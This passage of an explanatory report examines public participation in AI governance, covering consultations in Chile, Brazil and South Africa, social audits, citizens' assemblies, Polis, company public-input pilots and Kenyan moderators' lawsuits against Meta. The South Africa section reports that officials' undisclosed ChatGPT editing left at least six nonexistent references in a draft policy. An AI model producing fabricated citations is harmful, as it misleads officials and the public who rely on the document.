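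Chile's policy sets goals for the government but doesn't bind companies, which would require a law. In May 2024, the government sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Legislators can change or drop anything people asked for in the regional meetings.

### Brazil's hearings on Bill 2338/2023

Brazil published an AI strategy in 2021 and then began work on an AI law. A commission of legal experts drafted the text that became Bill 2338/2023, which received nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The Senate approved an amended version on 10 December 2024. The approved text classifies AI systems by their likely effect on people's lives and fundamental rights, and includes protections for work, safety and health.

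Party negotiators settled some of the hardest questions. Five days before the final vote, the government and opposition made a deal that let the bill through a Senate committee. They had been arguing over whether AI systems should have to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Brasil de Fato reported that Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, removed some passages to get the deal. The committee didn't record individual votes, so citizens who had asked for stronger rules couldn't look up which senators had opposed them. An earlier Brasil de Fato article had accused the government itself of helping to dismantle a more protective proposal.

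The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee there held 11 hearings with outside speakers between June and September. Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025) classified the speakers by sector in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. The table groups their results by subject and shows the average where a subject had two hearings.

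| Subject | Hearings | Companies | Government | Civil society | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and models of regulation | 2 | 38% | 23% | 31% | 8% |
| Fundamental rights | 1 | 29% | 14% | 29% | 29% |
| Governance structure | 1 | 29% | 57% | 14% | 0% |
| National competitiveness | 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Infrastructure, funding and supervised trials | 2 | 42% | 21% | 0% | 38% |
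| Generative AI and copyright | 2 | 20% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Public services and critical infrastructure | 2 | 21% | 46% | 6% | 27% |
| Average of all hearings | 11 | 33% | 28% | 22% | 18% |

The researchers' average here is 17.6%, calculated from the individual hearings. Rodrigues and colleagues print 15%, which leaves their four sectors short of 100%.

Companies were the largest group. Civil society averaged 22%, but only 13% without the two copyright hearings. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders have a direct financial interest in copyright, and some of their associations may be more like an industry lobby than a patients' group. Rodrigues and colleagues chose not to assess whether each organisation genuinely represented civil society.

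The hearings on infrastructure had no civil society speakers. Data centres were a major topic throughout the series, and some speakers thought their environmental damage outweighed their benefits. People who live beside data centres have a lot to say about this, and some have taken their disputes outside official consultations.

The Senate had kept a demand from copyright holders in the bill, in a chapter that would have AI developers pay for works used in training. In the Chamber, cultural and publishing groups defended this chapter. Most technology companies replied that getting licences in advance was impractical, and proposed that rights holders opt out electronically. Other speakers raised ideas that the Senate had barely discussed, including allowing AI in healthcare only after formal proof that it works and setting up digital ethics committees modelled on those that review medical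 research.

The Chamber published recordings, transcripts and written summaries of the hearings, such as Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) in *Informação Técnica*, so anyone can compare the speakers' requests with the final text. But a match wouldn't prove that a hearing caused a change, since companies and campaigners also talk to legislators in private.

In October 2025 the committee began a series of regional seminars with a narrower purpose. Its chair, Luísa Canziani, said they would explore successful uses of AI in Brazil. That focus would have left little room for accounts of harm, such as that of a claimant whom software had wrongly refused. At a workshop described in United Nations University's *Learning from the Global Majority* (2025), the researcher José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira argued that Brazil's digital strategies also lacked meaningful consultation with Indigenous peoples.

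The committee had planned to finish its report by 25 November 2025 and vote by the end of that year, according to *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), by the Comissão Especial sobre o PL 2338/2023. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reported that, on 26 May 2026, the bill was still waiting to return to the Chamber's agenda, now with a companion government bill to create a national system for regulating AI. Nearly eight months after the last hearing, it was unclear which of the speakers' demands the final text would include.

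### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa consulted the public in two rounds, and the second collapsed after 16 days. The first round, on a short policy framework, ran from 25 October to 29 November 2024, according to Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework*. The communications department received 32 submissions, in a country of more than 60 million people.

The full draft appeared on 10 April 2026, with comments due by 10 June. The 86-page text proposed an AI ombudsperson to receive complaints about automated decisions and a fund to compensate victims when nobody could establish liability. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department as calling the text a "work-in-progress" that would need extensive consultation.

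On 25 April the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references didn't exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day, though some accounts give the date as 27 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy".

A month later, officials gave Parliament a fuller account, described in Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Two suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. The department's director-general also pointed to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, but she didn't confirm that the false references had come from it. Malatsi accepted that both the department's staff and its systems had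 failed, and Parliament's committee was not satisfied with the explanation, ITWeb reported.

The ombudsperson and the compensation fund may still have been good ideas despite the false references, and the department could have corrected the list, extended the deadline and kept the discussion going. But readers would then have wondered how much of the remaining text ChatGPT had written and whether anyone had checked it. Withdrawal was defensible, although it took far more of the public's time than necessary.

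Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the policy as advisers, while the department remained responsible for drafting. The department then planned to publish a new version for comment in January 2027. By October 2026 that plan had slipped, and the redraft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In April 2026, the law firm Fasken had expected the final policy by the end of March 2027, in *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026).

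Meanwhile, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported in July that the government would now provide guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. The April draft had also planned sector strategies, but alongside central rules for high-risk uses. A nurses' union may welcome a strategy written for healthcare. But an organisation for disabled people, whose members deal with hospitals, banks, schools and employers, might have to answer a separate consultation for each sector.

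South Africa's redrafted AI policy will stay secret until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that even Parliament's communications committee could not get a briefing on the redraft in November, because officials said they had no mandate to give one. The committee was considering a dedicated AI law at the time.

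The experts can therefore influence the redraft months before the public sees it. Some campaigners also tried to use the delay to influence it early. Lorgat (2026), in *South Africa's AI Policy*, described a civil society working group that planned to meet in mid-May to discuss the withdrawn text. He wanted the next version to protect workers' right to organise, let communities reject data centres and make companies prove a system is safe before deploying it. But he doubted that the government would change much besides the footnotes.

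### Who submits and who is heard

Critics of consultation say that it favours companies and organisations in the capital. The evidence from these three countries supports part of this claim.

In Brazil, companies had the largest share of speaking places but not a majority, and they were the largest group in only some of the hearings. In Chile, about 86% of the online replies came from individuals. Companies probably have an advantage in other ways, since they can afford lawyers to draft amendments and staff to visit legislators, but neither set of figures measures this. A public register of meetings between legislators and lobbyists would help measure it.

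Evidence of a capital-city bias is also mixed. The Santiago region has about 40% of Chile's population and produced 51% of the country's online replies, so it was moderately overrepresented. The Brazilian study classified speakers by sector, not location.

Chile's consultation was most clearly biased towards educated men. Only about 3% of respondents had no education beyond secondary school, although this group makes up a large part of the adult population. Moving the consultation out of Santiago wouldn't correct this by itself, because highly educated people in other cities can fill in a web form just as easily.

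Governments could pay local organisations to hold meetings, and record who came and what they asked for. They could also choose participants by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do. Or they could ask people about decisions that have already affected them, which people can discuss without reading an 86-page draft.

### How India's social audits work

In an Indian social audit, residents compare official records with what they received. The method grew out of public hearings in Rajasthan in the 1990s, where campaigners read government accounts aloud to villagers, who could then point out wages for people who had never worked and payments for buildings that didn't exist.

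India's 2005 rural employment act, which guaranteed paid work to rural households, required such audits. A replacement law that Parliament passed in December 2025 keeps them.

The auditors first obtain a village's attendance lists, bills and payment records, then go door to door to check them with residents. The records may show that a woman worked 12 days and received 3,600 rupees, while she says she worked eight days and received 2,400. The auditors read out the discrepancy at a public hearing, where the responsible official has to answer in front of people who know whether she was there.

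The woman doesn't need to understand public accounting, because she knows what she was paid. The weak point is recovering the money. In the four years to 2021, auditors found that about 9.35 billion rupees had gone missing from the employment programme, and officials had recovered little more than 1% of it.

Before the New Delhi summit, Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies, who co-chaired a research symposium on participatory AI, argued in the Deccan Herald that these audits offer a template that "can and must extend to AI".

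### Auditing software that decides welfare claims

Take a district where 1,000 households apply for a food allowance and software refuses 200 of them. The auditors would need several kinds of records:

- each application, with the decision and its date
- the personal data that the software used, and the database it came from
- the rule or score behind each refusal, and the version of the software
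- the name of any official who checked or changed the decision
- payments, complaints and appeals

A supplier may claim that some of these are trade secrets and refuse to release them, so the government should secure access in the contract before it buys the system.

Auditors would then visit all 200 refused households and a random 100 of the 800 approved ones. If they found that 40 of the refused households qualified for the allowance and five of the 100 approved ones did not, that would suggest about 40 mistaken approvals among all 800. With an estimated total of roughly 80 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the department could truthfully advertise the software as 92% accurate even though one in five refusals was wrong.

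The next step is to find the cause. Perhaps 30 of the 40 wrongly refused families were refused because the software matched someone in the household to a car owner with a similar name. A technician can correct the car record and run the claim again. If the software now approves it, the auditors have found the fault. This step matters more than in an ordinary social audit because a bad matching rule can affect every village in the state, rather than the one village a dishonest clerk cheats. Auditors in different places would need to pool their results, since two mistakes in one village could look like chance.

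A public hearing on welfare claims also needs more care than one on road building, because a claim may mention a disability, a debt or a violent husband, while a road crew's attendance list reveals little. Officials and the supplier should answer in public for the pattern of errors, but individual cases should come up only with the claimant's consent. People also need protection from officials who might punish them for speaking.

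After the hearing, the law should require the department to correct the errors. It could give the department 30 days to pay the 40 families what they had missed, fix the matching rule and recheck every refusal the rule had caused in the state. Until then, the software could still approve claims, but an official would have to review each refusal. Existing audits have recovered little money, so an independent body should check that the payments arrive.

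Residents would find predictive systems much harder to audit. A family can prove that it doesn't own a car, but it can't disprove a prediction that it has a 70% chance of committing fraud. A law could forbid officials to refuse a claim on the basis of a prediction alone.

In February 2026, Kapoor and Davies proposed extending social audits to AI, but they cited no AI system that residents had already audited this way. The closest precedent is in the Indian state of Telangana, where the government used software that linked official databases to identify households it considered ineligible for subsidised food. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled ration cards through field visits. Officials rather than residents did the checks, and they started only because of the court case.

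## Citizens' assemblies and large online deliberation

Anyone with internet access could answer Chile's online consultation, but most of those who did were men with degrees. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead use a lottery to choose a group that resembles the population. They usually pay members for their time, and give them days or weeks to learn about a subject before they make recommendations. Online tools require less of each person, so thousands can take part, but participants learn less. A government or company can usually ignore the results of either process.

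### A lottery for the whole world

The first citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world met online in late 2021 to discuss climate change. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage lottery. In the first stage, an algorithm picked 100 points on the map, giving densely populated places a higher chance. The population density data came from NASA, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

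Each seat represented 1% of humanity, or about 78 million people. India and China got 18 seats each, the United States five and Indonesia four. The 100 seats went to 49 countries and territories, so most countries had none.

If organisers repeated the draw today, India could expect about 18 seats and China about 17. Malawi, with some 22 million people, would have slightly less than a one in four chance of getting any seat, and Belize about one in 200. In 2021 even Mexico and Japan, with more than 120 million people each, got no seat, while Singapore, with fewer than six million, got one. Haiti, the Bahamas and all the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, also got no seat.

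The draw still gave the South a far larger share of seats than most international bodies do. By UNCTAD's list, 84 of the 100 seats went to Southern countries and territories, compared with just over half the places on the UN Panel.

Organisers could reserve seats for small countries, but this would make people's chances of selection in the lottery less equal. Small island developing states have less than 1% of the world's population, so reserving ten seats for them would give an islander more than ten times an Indian's chance of selection. It may be better to invite islanders as witnesses, who can describe what is happening to them without a seat.

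In the second stage, local organisations called community hosts each looked for four to six candidates within 200 kilometres of their point, which produced a pool of 675 people. A second draw selected one person for each point so that the final group matched the world's population by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. About a third of the members had never attended school or had left before the age of 12, and hardly anyone with so little schooling had answered Chile's consultation.

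The hosts' search for candidates was much less random than the draw. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, but some hosts recruited friends or people they knew from work. Pandemic restrictions kept many hosts from knocking on doors. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts in authoritarian countries had difficulty inviting random people to a political event.

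Curato and colleagues point out that recruiting through personal networks favours people who already have links to charities and campaign groups, but they also question whether an impersonal lottery is possible in a village where everybody knows everybody. The 2021 assembly was more varied than the respondents to a typical web form, but it was not a true random sample of humanity.

### From briefing to recommendations

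Members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks on the assembly. They received an information booklet and watched recorded talks by experts. They then discussed the material in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and met as a full assembly on Saturdays at noon UTC (8 p.m. in China). Editors combined the groups' notes into drafts, which all members could assess.

A committee of nine experts advised on the question, the speakers and the briefing material. It prioritized what the world could do within five years, which may explain why assembly members said little about more radical changes to the economy. They also rarely discussed how to adapt to a hotter climate, although many lived in vulnerable countries.

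Nobody in the discussions denied climate change, although 32% of members had told recruiters that they didn't consider it a global crisis. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have accepted that the climate was changing without calling it a crisis. Sceptics may also have felt out of place and kept quiet, since choosing members by lottery doesn't ensure that people with unpopular opinions are comfortable enough to speak.

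An assembly on AI would face the same problem with experts. Its members would probably discuss losing control of advanced models if all the speakers came from frontier laboratories, and pay if they were all labour lawyers. Members could partly correct this by calling their own witnesses and questioning them live. The 2021 members had few opportunities to do so because the talks were recorded, and Curato and colleagues recommend having experts available in the small groups.

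English was the common language, so many members relied on their host or a translator, and the quality of translation varied. Translation also takes time. If five people share a two-hour session equally, each can speak for 24 minutes, but only for about 12 if someone has to repeat everything in another language. A hurried translator might reduce a farmer's story about a failed harvest to "she is worried about drought" and lose the detail that could have persuaded others.

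Members often treated the facilitators as teachers and each other as classmates. Curato and colleagues therefore judged the assembly better at helping members learn together than at getting them to argue and decide together. Members were most engaged when they could express themselves through videos or songs. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent, but it was quite critical.

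### What happened to the People's Declaration

The assembly presented its conclusions, the People's Declaration, at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the conference nor any individual government formally endorsed the recommendations. Guterres and the conference's president, Alok Sharma, praised the project, but neither had to act on the recommendations.

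Part of the problem was that the organisers announced the declaration on the first day of the conference, after governments had done much of their negotiating. The organisers had also received their funding late and had few contacts in climate diplomacy.

The other cause was the organisers' decision not to actively seek a formal endorsement from the UN climate body, which they made to stop powerful institutions from taking over the assembly. They also considered encouraging members to discuss coal and other fossil fuels, which they expected to be prominent in Glasgow, but decided against it. This protected the members' freedom but made their recommendations less useful to negotiators.

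Many members were disappointed. At the start, about 70% of those surveyed expected the assembly to make a considerable difference or a lot of difference, but after COP26 only slightly more than half still thought so. The organisers later admitted that they had raised expectations too high. But many members were proud to have taken part and thought it had been worthwhile for themselves and their communities.

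Conway-Lamb and colleagues recommend closer two-way links between assemblies and institutions. For example, an institution could tell an assembly which decisions are still open and when it will make them, while members would remain free to criticise the options.

A second global assembly, on food and climate, met from 17 January to 14 March 2026. *Climate and food from a global perspective*, by the German democracy group Mehr Demokratie, describes 14 three-hour online sessions with 105 members from 60 countries and territories. The members produced the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. This time the organisers worked with the Brazilian presidency of the COP30 climate conference. The timing was still awkward, because the members began deliberating two months after governments had left the conference in Belém.

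### How Polis scores agreement

Polis is an open-source tool for collecting opinions online. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). The software records these votes as 1, −1 and 0. It places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, then sorts them into two to five opinion groups. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

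Polis then looks for statements that every group tends to support. For each group, it takes the number of people who agree with a statement (A) and the total number of votes on it (N), and calculates:

(A + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

It multiplies the results for all the groups to get the agreement score. Suppose a health ministry asks people about software that ranks patients in rural clinics, and their votes form two groups.

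| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Overall support | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every clinic should start using the software now | 80 of 100 | 10 of 40 | 64% | 0.21 |
| The software may rank patients if a nurse can overrule it | 65 of 100 | 26 of 40 | 65% | 0.42 |

The first score is (81 ÷ 102) × (11 ÷ 42), and the second is (66 ÷ 102) × (27 ÷ 42). The statements have almost equal overall support, so an ordinary poll would hardly distinguish between them. Polis gives the second statement twice the score because most people in both groups accept it. A low figure in either group reduces the product, so the larger group can't outvote the smaller one.

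The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from having too much effect. If only two people in a group have voted and both agree, the group's figure is 3/4 instead of 1. With no votes, it is 1/2.

Because the agreement score is calculated by multiplication, it falls as the number of groups rises, and 65% support in each of five large groups would give a score of only about 0.12. Scores can therefore be compared between statements within one conversation, but not between conversations with different numbers of groups. The groups also depend on who takes part, so if patients without phones never vote, Polis can't protect them as a minority.

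Vague statements can get high scores. Almost everyone would agree that clinics should keep patients safe, but that gives the ministry no guidance on the software. People may also support two statements that conflict. If the software runs on a server abroad, for example, they may support giving it to every clinic and also support keeping all patient records in the district. An assembly could discuss that conflict and choose. With Polis, participants vote on each statement separately, so officials may have to make the choice themselves.

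Moderators also have some power, because they can supply the first statements and remove others. Small and colleagues, several of whom work on Polis, present its use in Taiwan as the most important in government. People there used it to discuss how to regulate Uber and Airbnb, among other subjects.

### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 several AI companies tried asking the public how their models should behave. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) calls Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums promising pilots, but notes there was no standard way to judge how democratic such processes were.

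Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, using Polis. The participants wrote more than 1,100 statements. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a small experimental version of Claude. About half of this public constitution overlapped with the company's own. The model trained on it did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the company's constitution, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

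By training and testing a model, Anthropic showed that public input could change a system's behaviour without making it less capable. But the participants were all American, so nobody in Nigeria or India had a vote on principles for a product sold around the world. The exercise also had little lasting effect on the company's main models. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from it, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution.

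OpenAI held a competition offering ten grants of $100,000 for ways to collect democratic input, and received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The ten winning teams tested their methods on questions about AI behaviour. In early 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build on their work. In 2025 it changed parts of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, after asking about 1,000 people for their views. OpenAI decided which of the competition's ideas to use.

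Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Brazil was the only country from the Global South. Participants received briefing material, discussed proposals in small groups and answered the same questions before and after. As in the other two experiments, the company could decide what to do with the results.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since tried to reach more countries through its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024. In each round, roughly 1,000 people from about 70 countries go online to answer questions about AI and vote on each other's answers. In one 2025 round, more than a third said they had felt that an AI system understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A developer that sees its chatbot mainly as an office tool might not think to test for such reactions.

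A sample of 1,000 people in 70 countries averages only about 14 per country. The results can reveal broad patterns, but they can't show whether Kenyans and Nigerians disagree. Recruiting online also leaves out people without internet access, as it does in opinion surveys. The project publishes its data, which researchers and companies can use to design tests, but no developer has to use it.

### A world assembly or local ones

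*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argues that a few companies and state-backed laboratories hold power over AI at the global level, while national laws mostly respond after harm has happened. Patel and Wilson run the organisations behind the Global Citizens' Assembly and planned for it to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. The assembly that met then discussed food and climate instead, and in May the campaign's supporters were still asking the UN to commit to working with an assembly on AI.

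In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of frontier laboratories and national governments. The assembly would partly address Pakistan's objection to letting a few countries choose the pace of frontier AI, because a lottery weighted by population would give most of the seats to people from the Global South.

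The climate assembly shows the difficulty with full independence, since nobody had promised to act on its advice. Governments could agree in advance to publish a reasoned reply to every recommendation, while having no say in choosing the members or witnesses.

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think the money would do more good if spent locally and regionally. They argue that no global public authority has the power to enforce an assembly's conclusions, and that global discussions tend to produce vague conclusions. As an example, they cite the 2021 declaration's call for all governments and people to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement, a statement negotiators could agree with without changing anything.

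Chwalisz heads an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, so the disagreement is about where to hold them rather than whether they work. She and Verhulst propose local and regional assemblies on subjects such as AI in hospitals or universities, whose members know the conditions and can see what happens to their advice. They also cite a database of 153 local measures on AI, which shows that cities and regions can govern AI but not that citizens' assemblies led to the measures.

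Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held a citizens' assembly on how its own government should use AI. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county had invited the residents to help, so it was clear that the county should respond to them. But Snohomish is a rich county in a country with many AI companies, so its assembly is weak evidence of what a district in Malawi could afford.

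The right level for an assembly depends on the decision. A district assembly could sensibly decide whether its clinics should use software to rank patients, and could check the results a few months later. It couldn't stop a company in California from releasing a model that helps people make a pathogen. Preventing that would need an agreement among governments, and a world assembly could advise them on how much risk people are willing to accept.

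In a local assembly, a village chief or party official may influence who attends, and a woman might not criticise the clinic in front of the people who run it. Choosing participants by lottery from a complete list of adults, if one exists, would help limit that influence. Separate discussion groups for women, or for patients, with no clinic staff present, could make it easier to criticise the clinic.

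### The citizens' track and its docking points

A coalition of campaigners and researchers wants to connect local deliberation to international meetings through a "citizens' track". They published their proposal on 6 July, the opening day of the UN Dialogue, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Davies's summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* asks the leaders of AI governance bodies to create "docking points", places in an official process where they would hear and consider the results of public deliberation.

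Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives examples of how citizens could take part in the Dialogue. They could contribute to the agenda before a meeting or have a speaking slot in the main programme. Members of assemblies in several countries could question experts at the Dialogue by video. Afterwards, the organisers would track how public input had shaped the discussion and tell the participants.

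With docking, the nurses and patients in the rural clinics might discuss the ranking software in their assembly months before the UN Dialogue. The co-chairs would combine the assembly's conclusions with those from other countries when choosing themes, and one of the patients would speak in a session on testing. In their summary, the co-chairs would then explain what they had done with the recommendation to test software in local languages.

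Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. In September, the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, published an update on designing the community assemblies. A separate coalition plans deliberative polling in more than 100 countries. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers questions, learns about and discusses the subject, then answers the same questions again so organisers can see how opinions change.

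The shorter formats could reach many more people. Davies describes a 2025 project for England's education department in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about AI with more than 1,000 students over six weeks. The students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers, and Davies credits the project with changing the government's standards for AI in schools. The department had commissioned the discussions and could change the standards itself. The UN Dialogue has no power to set standards, so linking discussions to it may affect only the wording of a summary.

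The campaign can draw on plenty of earlier work. The University of Sheffield reports that its case book covers more than 80 participatory processes on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These numbers indicate how widely people have tried the idea, but they don't measure how much influence the participants had.

If 300 community assemblies each send ten recommendations, a small team will have to reduce 3,000 proposals to a few pages, and it could easily favour those written in good English. Publishing the original recommendations with the team's summary would let participants check it for omissions. Self-organised assemblies also do not choose their members by lottery, so a company or political party could fill several with its supporters.

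A world assembly on AI would have to begin recruiting almost at once to be ready for the next UN Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In 2021 the climate assembly's organisers drew the locations in July, and its members presented the declaration at the start of November. Community conversations are a more realistic contribution to the New York meeting, and would leave time to prepare a formal assembly for 2028.

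### Power in 80 participatory projects

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined how much influence people have when they help design AI systems. The team searched computing conferences for papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and found 80. Two researchers coded each paper by the reason for participation, the decisions open to participants, who took part and how. The team also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

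| What the project offered participants | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| A chance to shape the user interface, such as how the system explains itself | 80 |
| More than one opportunity to take part | 18 |
| Input on technical choices, such as the type of model or the threshold for a decision | 8 |
| A role in shaping the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Involvement of community members throughout the project | 3 |
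| The option of rejecting AI | 0 |

Delgado and colleagues found only a handful of projects in which participants drove or owned any part of the design, though they don't calculate an overall share of projects that gave participants real decision-making power. Even by the weaker test of whether participants helped shape the system's purpose, only 10% of projects qualify. In the rural clinics example, most projects would have let nurses comment on the screen but not on whether the ministry should buy the software.

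Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Some used stand-ins, such as actors playing patients or employees with backgrounds similar to those of the intended users. Others trained a model on people's preferences and let it vote for them. One interviewee found that participants' priorities had changed a lot by the end of this exercise, so a model trained at the start would have misrepresented them.

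The interviewees often wanted to do more but lacked time or money. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues counter that participation can be worse than nothing if it wastes people's time or replaces a stronger form, such as negotiation with a nurses' union.

The review covers published research, mostly from computing conferences, so it may have missed unpublished work by charities, governments and communities. The papers may also leave out some of what participants did. The finding that nobody could reject AI is partly a result of how projects were selected, because a community that chose a radio programme instead would not appear in a search for AI projects. The review dates from 2023, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

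*The Right to AI* (2025), a smaller comparison of nine participatory projects, similarly finds that many gave priority to sharing knowledge over sharing power. Some still had practical benefits, so people can improve a product without controlling it. For example, when patients and clinicians helped design a medical system, the project reported less diagnostic bias.

### When participation becomes publicity

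Critics use the term "participation washing" for claims to include people without giving them more power. Suppose a company invites 1,000 people to discuss its chatbot, changes one sentence in its rules and then advertises the product as shaped by the public. The advertisement would lead customers and regulators to think the public had far more control than it did, even if the company told no lies and every participant enjoyed the discussion.

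*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that consulting a community can become a justification for deploying a system that the community has no further authority over. A developer can change the model a month after launch, when the workshops are over.

The charge applies only partly to the company experiments of 2023. Anthropic published its comparison of the two constitutions, so outsiders could see how little of the public version it had adopted. Publicizing a consultation can also be useful because it gives journalists a reason to ask what changed. The harm comes when people can't check a company's claims about a consultation against what it decided.

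A company or ministry could make that comparison easier by stating before the first meeting which decisions are still open and who will make them, and by giving a reasoned reply afterwards. An organiser who can't name any open decisions would have good reason to cancel the event.

Participants would also need some authority after launch. The OECD article describes its author's early-stage work with partners in Malawi on a voice-based system for reporting crises, in which community councils would oversee data practices, model updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, and councils can't keep reviewing updates without money for meetings.

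## How workers and communities apply pressure

People can also put pressure on AI companies without an invitation. Workers can sue or organise, residents can challenge a building permit, and speakers of a language can set terms for the use of their recordings. Their leverage comes from something a company needs, such as labour, land, water or data, and usually from a law or contract that lets them attach conditions to it.

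### Three lawsuits against Meta in Kenya

Content moderators look at violent or abusive material so that other people don't have to. Meta, which owns Facebook, hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, to do this work in Nairobi. Sama's staff also worked on ChatGPT. Hendrix (2023), in *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*, interviewed Richard Mathenge, who led a team there that reviewed toxic text to make the chatbot safer for its users. AI safety in the narrow sense therefore depended partly on people in Nairobi, few of whom had any say in how companies pursued it.

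Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, describes three lawsuits that were still going on in March 2026.

| Who sued | Filed | Main claims | Ruling that Kenya could hear the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | May 2022 | Human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting | February 2023, confirmed on appeal in September 2024 |
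| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group | December 2022 | Facebook spread hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war | April 2025 |
| 183 moderators | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, and an instruction to the next contractor not to hire them | 2023, confirmed on appeal in September 2024 |

The workers had to show that a Kenyan court could hear a claim against a foreign company before they could argue about their treatment. Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In Motaung's case, the judge kept Meta in the lawsuit partly because it offered its products in Kenya and earned advertising revenue from them. In the larger labour case, another judge found Meta to be the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software to review posts.

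Even after the first ruling, Motaung's lawyers needed permission to serve papers on Meta in the United States and Ireland, which they got in January 2024. Nothias thinks Meta challenged the ruling mainly to stall. Whatever its motive, a large company can withstand that kind of delay much better than an unemployed moderator.

The 183 moderators also won temporary orders in June 2023 that required Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal then let the case continue but set aside orders on working conditions that were meant to protect the moderators in the meantime. It did so because the judge had made final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

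It is unclear how much money is at stake. AP reported that about 185 moderators wanted $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. Nothias gives the same figure, 1.6 billion, for a compensation fund that the Ethiopian petitioners want for victims of hateful posts. The figure fits the fund better, since a fund could have a very large number of claimants. In a newer case, 30 former moderators are asking for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million shillings (a little under $1 million) each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

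By late 2026 the workers had won important rulings on jurisdiction but were still pressing for compensation. On 17 November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights organisation, wanted payments for affected workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

### How a moderation office helped Ethiopian petitioners

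One of the Ethiopian petitioners, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor. Facebook posts identified his father as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel party. In November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead.

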